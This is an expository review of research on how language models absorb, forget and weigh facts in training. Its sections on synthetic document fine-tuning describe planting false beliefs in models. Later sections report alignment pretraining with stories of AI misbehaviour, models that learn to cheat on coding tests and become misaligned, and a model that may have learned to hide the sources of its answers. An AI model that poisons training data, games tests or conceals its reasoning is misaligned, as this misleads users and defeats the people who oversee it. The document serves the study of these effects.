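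The problem was milder for real facts. GPT-4 named celebrities' parents correctly 79% of the time, but when given the names of those parents, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. Post-training against revealing personal information might explain part of this gap, but base models from the Llama 1 family were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why the direction matters

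The log loss on a name-first sentence has two main parts:

−log p(name) − log p(description | name)

Training on a sentence that gives the name first raises p(name) and p(description | name). The reverse question depends on p(name | description), which is not part of the penalty. Bayes' rule links the two conditional probabilities, but applying it would not reduce the network's penalty on this sentence. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step may store the description with the name, but that nothing in the penalty causes it to store the name with the description.

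A network could still learn from the rest of its corpus that people often state a fact in both orders, and make the reversed sentence more probable. That should lower its loss on real text. Berglund and colleagues included a third group of facts in both orders to encourage this, but it made no difference. Reversing every sentence would also cause errors, since "Paris is a city" does not mean that a city is Paris. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid inverse.

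If left-to-right prediction causes the reversal curse, a model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it should avoid the curse. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT, which works this way, does avoid it. Left-to-right models also do well if the corpus states facts in both orders. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), including both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly equal.

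Real corpora often don't supply both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens, because a few things are mentioned very often and most only rarely. They train on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names left intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

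However, learning facts in both directions uses extra capacity. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a table of company records. Memorising the same facts forwards and backwards was no easier than memorising one set forwards and an unrelated set backwards, so the models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts.

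### Recognising an answer and producing it

The reversal curse is much weaker in recent models, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that, without reasoning first, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions about facts it had stored and 74% of reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models they tested still did worse on reverse questions.

The difference disappeared when the models only had to recognise the answer. On multiple-choice questions, nine models did better in the reverse direction and four did about equally well in both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and that the difficulty lies in recalling it.

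Multiple-choice questions can't fully establish this, because the options supply the missing name. A model that has stored only "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" could start from the option "Oasis" and check it against the question in the stored direction. Reasoning cut GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, and it might help in the same way, by letting the model write down candidate names and test them.

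The smaller gap also doesn't show that newer networks generalise better from seeing a fact in one order, because the web may state a fact from Wikipedia in both orders. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling every sentence about their invented people.

### Facts written one after another

Later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, even when the two sets of facts are unrelated. One model that Lu and colleagues trained only on a set of book authors memorised 76% of them. When they then trained it on the longitudes of companies, its score on authors fell to zero.

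O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied how the form of later text affects a model's retention of earlier facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts in sequence, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." For each fact, they used either a single statement repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 if it had been trained on repeated statements, and 46% if it had been trained on varied examples.

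A second experiment separated the form of the early fact from the form of the later ones. The researchers trained the model on one fact, then on ten others, and repeated this for 24 early facts. The table shows how many questions about the early fact the model still answered correctly.

| Form of the early fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
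| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The form of the early fact made no clear difference. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention by about 38 percentage points.

One possible reason models lose the use of early facts is that repeating a sentence teaches them to produce its content in answer to almost anything. O'Neill and colleagues examined 327 wrong answers about early facts that the model could no longer use after 20 rounds of repeated statements. Of these, 225 contained material from a later fact. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes similar errors. In one, a model that had confidently called sand grey called it vermilion after training on a new fact.

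But repeated statements also changed the model's weights more than varied examples did, so the benefit of varied examples may come partly from changing the weights less. Even with varied examples, the model's score on 100 general test questions fell from 81% to 62% after training on 20 facts.

Forgotten facts were not entirely erased. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about an early fact trained as a repeated statement, but the log-probability of the original statement typically kept 69% of its increase from training. This is indirect evidence, since it doesn't show that anyone could recover the fact.

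### Traces of the training order

Training also leaves traces of when a model encountered something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in six stages on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, with different people in each stage. They replaced the names with random strings, so the model could not link the facts to its earlier training.

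The researchers then asked the model new questions, such as what a string meant, and trained probes on its activations. The probes could distinguish the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy for people whose strings were not used to train them. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart. The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training, and the lines from four separate runs were roughly parallel.

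Next, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on all six groups mixed together for 30 more epochs, or passes through the data. The probes could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Minimizing log loss did not require the model to keep or remove the distinction.

Differences between the groups themselves might have helped the probes. To check, the researchers mixed the six groups from the start, and accuracy fell to 50%. It was also 50% on the model before fine-tuning and when they shuffled the probes' labels. They also matched the early and late examples on the size and spread of the activations, and separately on measures of the model's confidence. At most positions in the text, this had little effect beyond that of training the probes on less data.

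It is less clear what the signal measures. When the researchers trained the model again on an earlier group, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the signal doesn't record when the model first saw a group. Training on one group for 15 epochs instead of five also moved it towards that end. Recency alone can't explain the 63% either, because by then the model had trained on every group equally recently. Strings the model had never trained on lay at the opposite end from the most recent ones, so the line may partly reflect familiarity.

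After further fine-tuning, one model learned to report which of two training stages a new string came from, with 80% accuracy. That doesn't show that models use this information in ordinary answers, or that they would trust a recent claim more than an old one. The stages covered different people, so they never contradicted each other. The experiments were also limited to fine-tuning models with up to 8 billion parameters.

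### When a later document contradicts an earlier one

Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested contradictions directly, with models of 110 million to 682 million parameters trained from scratch. Their corpus describes at least 25,000 invented people, each in 1,000 records dated from 2000 to 2024. People change jobs, so a record from 2020 may contradict one from 2010. The researchers trained some models on the records in date order and others on the same records in shuffled order.

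Models trained on records in date order knew the most recent facts but did badly on earlier years, even when both the records and the questions gave the year. Models trained on shuffled, dated records did well on all the years tested.

Zhao and Zhu explain why dates help only when the records are shuffled. In any stretch of training, the most that a predictor can gain from the year is

lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = I(value; year | person, attribute)

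The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the year reveals about a fact such as a person's employer once the person is known. In date order, neighbouring records of one person nearly always list the same employer, so this quantity is close to zero and the model gains little from using the year. In a shuffled corpus, records of the same person with different employers can appear close together, and only the year distinguishes them.

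If a corpus is shuffled and its records are undated, later records influence a predictor no more than earlier ones. Suppose a person works at one company for 15 years and then at another for 10, and the corpus has the same number of records for each year. A predictor minimizes log loss by giving the old employer a probability of 60% and the current one 40%.

Zhao and Zhu also measured how much contradicting text it takes to change a model's answer. They fine-tuned each model on a sentence giving a new value, such as a new employer, until the model gave the new value a higher probability than the old one. The table gives the typical number of training steps for models trained without dates.

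| Parameters | Trained in date order | Trained on shuffled records |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 51 | 88 |
| 350 million | 50 | 116 |
| 682 million | 49 | 118 |

The later statement wins in every case, but it takes longer to win in a model trained on shuffled text. A simple formula predicts the number of steps well:

N = D / (ηA‖g‖)

Here D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the learning rate, ‖g‖ is the size of the first gradient (how strongly the new sentence pulls on the weights), and A is a constant fitted once for all the models. In the largest pair, the ordered model's gap was 1.10 times as large as the other model's, and its gradient was 2.40 times as large. The formula predicts that the ordered model needs 46% as many steps as the other model, and it needed 42%.

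A developer can combine the two arrangements. When Zhao and Zhu shuffled the older records and kept the recent ones in order, the model answered well about both past and present and still updated more quickly.

### Old and new facts in real corpora

Models trained on real text show no such preference for the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or chief executive. When asked who holds the post, the models gave the outdated name a higher probability than the new one in 53% to 54% of cases.

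Some of these errors occur because the model never learned the new name. To isolate the others, Hossain and colleagues looked at cases where a model could produce the new name when the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these cases, depending on the model, it preferred the old name when the question had no date and the new name when it had one. Adding a date to the start of the prompt recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which a date helped.

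Nobody controlled the order of training here. Hossain and colleagues suggest that older names may win because they appear more often in the corpus, but they did not test this directly. Style can also matter. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that models trained on conflicting texts tended to favour those written like newspapers or scientific reports, perhaps because such texts agree more often with the rest of the corpus.

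The order of statements affects models differently in a prompt than in training. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave models prompts in which a value changed repeatedly. In every model tested, earlier values interfered with recall of later ones much more than the reverse.

Evidence from full pretraining is scarce. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) compares 6-billion-parameter models trained on Common Crawl snapshots in date order with models trained on shuffled text. The models answered over 7,000 questions about facts tied to particular times. The models trained in date order had more up-to-date knowledge and were more accurate about dates, and they did as well as the shuffled models on general language tasks. The shuffled models did best on older facts, possibly because those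 appear more often on the web.

The ordered models were better with dates, whereas Zhao and Zhu's lost track of earlier years. One likely reason is that a web page from 2024 often restates what happened in 2010, while each invented record covers a single year. Pilchen and colleagues did not plant contradictions, so their results don't show how a large model treats a claim that a later page denies. Training in date order should help with facts that change, such as who holds an office, but it could equally lead a model to favour a recent rumour over an older, correct account.

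## Invented documents added to training

Researchers can write a rumour themselves and train a model on it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one model writes thousands of varied documents, all written as if a chosen claim were true, and another model trains on them as ordinary text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to plant claims, for example that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They started with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. A model used this description to generate kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for specific documents of each kind, which it wrote and revised. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost about $80 per claim. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training,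 on the mixture.

The invented documents imitate what many writers would produce if the state of the world, w in the formula for the generating process, were different. A real change in how people bake would affect recipes, oven manuals and kitchen safety rules, so the documents need to cover all of these. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied without changing their number, the model's answers to direct questions about the claim hardly changed, but it used the claim much more in related reasoning.

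### Testing how deeply a model holds a claim

A model might repeat a claim without treating it like the facts it learned from its original corpus. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, divided into four groups, and tested each claim in three ways.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
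| False versions of earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They first tested whether the model used the claim when nobody had mentioned it. For the baking claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The model usually answered as if the claim were true, though less often for the obvious falsehoods.

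The second test measured whether the models kept affirming the false claims when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should rely on common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The models kept affirming most claims, but not some of the obviously false ones. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

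Longer reasoning did little to correct the planted claims. The researchers planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to think critically. It switched between the true and false versions in at most 10% of its reasoning. In one case, it noted that 350 °F is common advice but still chose the planted figure of 450 °F.

In the third test, the researchers used probes to look inside the model. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most planted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. The researchers then used a stricter probe to look for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 subjects on which they had planted nothing, and tested the probe on each subject after training it on the other 59. It detected most of the falsehoods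 but missed all those about events after the original training data ended, as well as three of the five false versions of earlier events.

Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim. The probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

The researchers also tried two simpler methods. When they put a claim in the model's instructions, using the best of 20 prompts, the model used it in related reasoning but often abandoned it when challenged. Editing the weights directly to link a subject to a new answer worked badly throughout. Such edits are designed for short facts like the capital of France, so the researchers had to break each claim's story into single sentences to use them. The comparison therefore somewhat favours the documents.

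### Plausible claims and credible sources

The more plausible a false claim was to the original model, the more deeply the documents could implant it. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by the probability the original model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this measure explained nearly 60% of the variation in success between claims. The model's own plausibility ratings were much less informative.

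Most claims began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Obvious falsehoods benefited from more documents, and variety among the documents mattered more for them than for other claims. For one such falsehood, 80% of answers fit the claim after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% did after training on 2,000 documents repeated for the same number of steps.

The apparent credibility of the sources made little difference. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous or believable invented ones, or removed them, the model accepted the claims equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered acceptance on some tests. It mattered much more that the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with each other.

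All of the invented documents supported the same claim, so a predictor could gain little by learning which sources to trust. It could gain much more from a corpus whose writers disagree, so this result doesn't show that models ignore credibility in general.

### Documents with warnings

Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the document's false parts. Both warnings made the model less likely to accept obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily identified them as false from the warning.

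Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found the same problem with documents that contain repeated warnings that their claims are false. One set described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, alongside statements that the story was false. After training, the models answered a wide range of questions as if Sheeran had won. Training raised the average rate at which Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, expressed belief in the paper's invented claims from 2.5% to 88.6%. When given the same documents in a prompt, models identified the claims as false.

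Log loss may explain this. An ideal predictor could learn to use the claim only in documents that carry the warning. But training on those documents rewards the model for predicting text about a world in which the claim is true, and doesn't penalise it for using the claim elsewhere. Ordinary web pages in the training mixture could penalise that, but few of them would mention the subject.

In one version of the experiment, Slocum and colleagues prevented the model from adopting the false claims by training it on conversations instead of documents. The conversations included instructions that described the false world and told the model to pretend it was real. Once the researchers removed the instructions, the model no longer gave the false answers. They think training had changed how the model plays a role, rather than how it answers when it is supposed to be truthful. The same instruction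 was less effective at preventing the model from adopting the claims when it appeared in a document.

Teaching a model to give answers it considers false can do other harm. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers chose 12 facts on which a model strongly preferred the true answer, then trained it to give a false answer and never admit that it was false, which also made the model misaligned. Training it on a coherent account of a world in which the false answer was true caused a different degree of misalignment, so how a false claim is framed can affect more than whether the model accepts it.

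Models can also recognise invented documents that carry no warning. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how artificial 40 of the documents looked. It rated those on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with a warning, yet training on them still changed its answers. After training, the model rated the documents as more realistic than it had before, and for some plausible claims, as more realistic than real web pages. Training a model first on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the technique didn't protect it either.

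### Claims placed in a prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally requires a new training run for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead tried to train one model to accept any claim in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by the claim it supported, then tested the model on new claims.

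The researchers counted a success only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000 claims. On questions about a claim's consequences, the model did nearly as well as models trained on 10,000 documents about that claim alone, except when the questions concerned events after its original training data ended.

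Under pressure, though, the model was more likely to stop asserting a claim than models trained on documents about that claim alone. In one test, a user asked about a claim, asked whether the model was sure, and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt. This made the model more resistant to the user's objections, but still less resistant than the models trained on a single claim. The reward was also similar to the researchers' measure of belief, so the model may have learned to hide where its answers came from instead of holding the claims more firmly.

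### When fiction starts to seem real

One clear advantage of the model that took claims from its prompt was that it could still tell most real things from invented ones. Training on documents about a single claim damages this ability. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) also found this in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, and they call the problem reality drift.

Researchers trained models on documents about an AI system with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself, then asked the models whether unrelated people, companies and drugs were real or fictional. The table gives the probability that Qwen3-14B assigned to "real".

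| | Original model | Documents added after post-training | Documents added to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner* | 3% | 53% | 18% |

For the last column, the researchers trained the base model on the documents and added the changes in its weights to the finished assistant. This caused less damage than training the assistant directly, which they suspect interferes with what it learned in post-training. Another possible cause of the damage is that the model learned from the documents to treat invented companies as real and applied this too widely.

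A high rate of belief in a planted claim can be misleading, because the model may have become more likely to accept claims in general. Starting each document with a fixed tag, as Slocum and colleagues did, roughly halved the probability one model assigned to fictional and made-up things being real. It also weakened the habit the documents were meant to teach.

### Reactions and the beliefs behind them

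A text can convey a belief without stating it. A predictor that infers what kind of person is writing, as models did with the invented encyclopedia, might learn the belief from the writer's reactions alone.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this with the beliefs that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and with the opposite of each. For each of the six beliefs, they had GPT-4o write about 343 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The researchers then trained ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the reactions for one belief at a time.

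They measured the effect with a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counts as the model's choice. The main results cover types of question absent from training, such as what the person would do next, what they would notice, or why the event had happened.

Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training on reactions from that belief, they chose it 31% to 41% of the time, an increase of 14 to 24 percentage points. The increase appeared in all ten models.

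Wu and colleagues tested several simpler explanations:

- Training itself might have caused the shift. Models trained on emotionally neutral replies to the same events didn't show it.
- The questionnaire might have resembled the training text. No reply appeared in both, and removing the most similar items changed the result by at most 2.2 points.
- Some reactions might have given the belief away. Training on the half from which the belief was harder to infer produced a smaller shift overall, but it spread to other kinds of question in the same proportion.
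- The models might simply have become more negative or positive. Among replies of the right kind, negative or positive, they chose the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For "unlovable", however, "worthless" replies increased more.

As with the warnings, presenting the reactions differently reduced the effect but did not remove it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22 points when they were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet.

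On factual questions that both groups of models could answer correctly, the group trained on "incapable" reactions also chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the group trained on "capable" ones. Without that option, the two groups answered about the same number of questions correctly.

One check weakens the claim that the models acquired a belief that guides how they respond to each situation. Some replies might have become more likely regardless of the question, so the researchers subtracted each reply's score after a neutral opening. After this correction, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 6 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over similar ones. The training seems mainly to have made certain kinds of reply more likely in general. The "I don't know" result is better evidence of a broader change, because it comes from questions unlike anything in the training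 text.

### Text about AI systems

An assistant's reply is, in part, a prediction of what an AI system would say. Stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people could therefore make a model trained on them more likely to deceive people.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They removed most discussion of AI from one corpus and added invented documents to two others. These documents made up about 1% of the text and showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one corpus and well in the other. The models then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often base models chose the bad action.

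| Corpus | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios they didn't cover. The evidence that text about bad behaviour causes harm is weaker. Adding more of it made no difference in the other scenarios. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 51% score need not reflect a preference for bad actions. The lower scores after removing AI text are better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI has some effect.

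Much of the benefit remained after post-training. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning more about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to discourage in post-training.

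The documents worked even when added only at the end of training. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples at that stage led to a rate of 15% after post-training, compared with 13% when ten times as many tokens were spread throughout. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that whether planting works depends more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the corpus. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text is also enough to influence how larger models behave.

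They acknowledge that their models were small, that they trained each version only once, and that choosing between two written actions is a simple test. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers used some of the same documents to train a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. They added the documents after the main training on text, then trained the model to reason, with no safety training.

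On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on good examples still did best and the one trained on bad examples worst, though the differences were smaller. OpenAI found no consistent difference between these two models in realistic conversations or in tasks where they acted as agents. In conversations, both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set, possibly because both sets made the subject of good and bad AI behaviour more prominent. The researchers say the effects of the bad examples tend to disappear after reasoning training, but their multiple-choice results still show a difference.

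### Implanted motives and later training

Documents might help more by changing what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents discussing a specification, a developer's description of how its model should behave. Models trained on documents about different specifications then learned different values from identical fine-tuning. In a single run described in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), behaviour taught this way also survived later, unrelated training better than behaviour taught by fine-tuning alone.

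Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a few contrary examples can override the documents. Their models choose which ship to send on a trading run. They trained one model first on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

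The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so every example that could distinguish between them pointed to profit. Even an ideal predictor should change its forecast given that evidence. But a few mistaken examples could easily slip into real post-training data, and talking to the model would not reveal the change, since the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

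The documents also compensated only partly for rules that the examples left out. Baines and colleagues gave models examples of five of the charter's seven rules and covered the other two only in the documents. In their largest model, the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%. Compliance was lower when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

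*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a similar gap between a model's statements and what it learns later. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can become misaligned more generally, but telling them during this training that cheating is acceptable can prevent the broader misalignment. The researchers tried to get the same effect before the training began by first training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present such cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests.

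The model passed tests, adapted from Slocum and colleagues, of how deeply it held the planted view. It defended the view in debate and applied it to related questions. After learning to cheat, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. An explicit instruction during training still prevented most of the harm.

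Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical opinions did work as intended: models that learned to cheat then expressed those opinions. Jose and Stastny think these documents worked because the links were new, while the first set had to replace an existing link between cheating and bad character. Many texts in the original corpus presumably describe cheating as wrong, and a model can learn to speak well of cheating without losing what it learned from those texts.

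## Labels that say where a text comes from

Developers usually discard a web page's address, author and date before training a model on it. A model can infer some of this from the wording, as one did with the unlabelled encyclopedia, but a label at the start of the text supplies it directly. In experiments with invented documents, warnings did little to stop models from absorbing plausible claims, but every document about a claim carried a warning, so the models never saw labels that distinguished accurate sources from inaccurate ones.

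### Two random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave a model labels of this kind. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing each name with a random string such as "xyz". Some documents were definitions that linked a string to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag of random letters. Others were questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".

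The researchers used two tags. In the first stage of training, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the questions had abc living in the United Kingdom. Definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model could connect them only through what it had stored in its weights.

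In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new strings, each with one of the two tags, and saw no questions. When the researchers then asked about these strings, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held across 20 runs. The second stage did not reward this difference, since it had no answers to predict and the model came to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from later text.

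The tags didn't have to be perfect. In another version, 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were correct and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were wrong. The model still absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. When the tags carried no information, the model ignored them and relied on the questions.

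The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. The researchers expected this, because a model can't detect that a definition of abc as Socrates is wrong unless it has already learned where Socrates lived. The effect appeared only when the name came last in the definition, which is consistent with the reversal curse. A weak version appeared in a small network trained from scratch on number puzzles, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier training on ordinary text.

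Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave some of the new definitions a third tag, which the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. This doesn't fit their other results, and they can't explain it. It didn't happen when they trained on the text of both stages together. The model may have learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag more than it learned to rely on those with the reliable one.

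### How a tag could change later learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss two mechanisms, which could both contribute. One is that the first stage changes the direction of later training steps. Training on a document moves the model's weights in some direction, and if a definition moves them in nearly the same direction as the questions about it, learning the definition also improves the answers. The researchers measured these directions for new strings and found that they were better aligned when the definition had the reliable tag.

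They suspect that training on small batches of documents favours weights for which different documents produce similar updates. Larger batches did weaken the effect, which nearly disappeared when one batch held almost the whole dataset. But the models also became worse at the task in general, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

The other possibility is that the model stores definitions with different tags in different places and learns to search only where the reliable ones are. It probably doesn't check the tag itself when it answers, since probes on its activations could not recover which tag a string's definition had carried, at least with the standard word order.

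Krasheninnikov and colleagues find it helpful to think of the model as having learned that one tag means "is" and the other "is not". But they note that this would not have predicted the result, since the training loss never rewards a model for applying those meanings to new definitions. When they used the words "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage, the "is" definitions had an advantage on questions about names but not on questions about facts such as the person's country.

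In all of these experiments, "reliable" means useful for predicting other text in the corpus. Suppose 50 websites copy a rumour site's claims, while only two repeat a medical journal's findings. A page from the rumour site then helps predict far more of the corpus, and a model could learn to absorb the site's next claim more readily than the journal's. The researchers themselves warn that text such as conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent.

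### Website addresses

A web page's address is a natural label for where its text comes from. In controlled experiments in 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li found that marking some documents with a special token helps a model learn from a mixture of useful and junk text. They expected domain names such as wikipedia.org to have a similar benefit (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi describe this work in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, 2025). Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a document counted as useful in those experiments because of how often its subject appeared, not because it agreed with other text.

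Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's name before each document, and for the last 10% they left it out so that the model would also work without it. They calculated the loss only on the document, so the model wasn't trained to predict the label. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without labels. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so training with labels took a third less data.

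Labels also improved results at other model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on two other web corpora. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment, though they argue that repeated runs would vary little. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, labels raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. Training on more unlabelled text raised it to 37.8%, so the results give little evidence that labels help with misconceptions in particular.

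Users can also supply an address themselves. On questions about everyday knowledge, the labelled model was right 54.7% of the time with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. The researchers also improved results with invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com. The model had evidently learned that some kinds of site answer questions better than others. Unlabelled models have to infer this from the writing alone.

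Fan and colleagues compared different labels, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They labelled 90% of the documents and mixed in the unlabelled 10% throughout training. The table gives the average score on nine tests whose questions had no labels.

| Label in training | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
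| Website address | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Topic and format | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Address and quality score | 45.8% | 46.1% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When tested with five worked examples, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the final score of the model trained without labels, 40% fewer than that model used. With no examples, the addresses made almost no difference. Quality scores and topics didn't help in either case, and adding them to the addresses removed the benefit.

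The failure of the quality scores is the most relevant result for truth, since they might seem the most direct guide to which pages to believe. The scores may have varied too little to be informative, because they measured how educational a page is and the corpus contained only pages already selected for that. An address also identifies a source much more precisely than a score from 0 to 5. Gao and colleagues ran tests in which they replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, and concluded that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

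Both studies found that addresses can help, but their results differ in the details. Gao and colleagues also had success with model-generated topics, whereas Fan and colleagues found no gain from topics and could not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' method. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain this. The gains are only about one percentage point in both studies, so small differences of this kind could matter.

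### When labels do harm

Labels can also deprive a model of practice at inferring the source from the text. Gao and colleagues saw this when they labelled every document throughout training. Tested without labels, the model scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model trained without labels.

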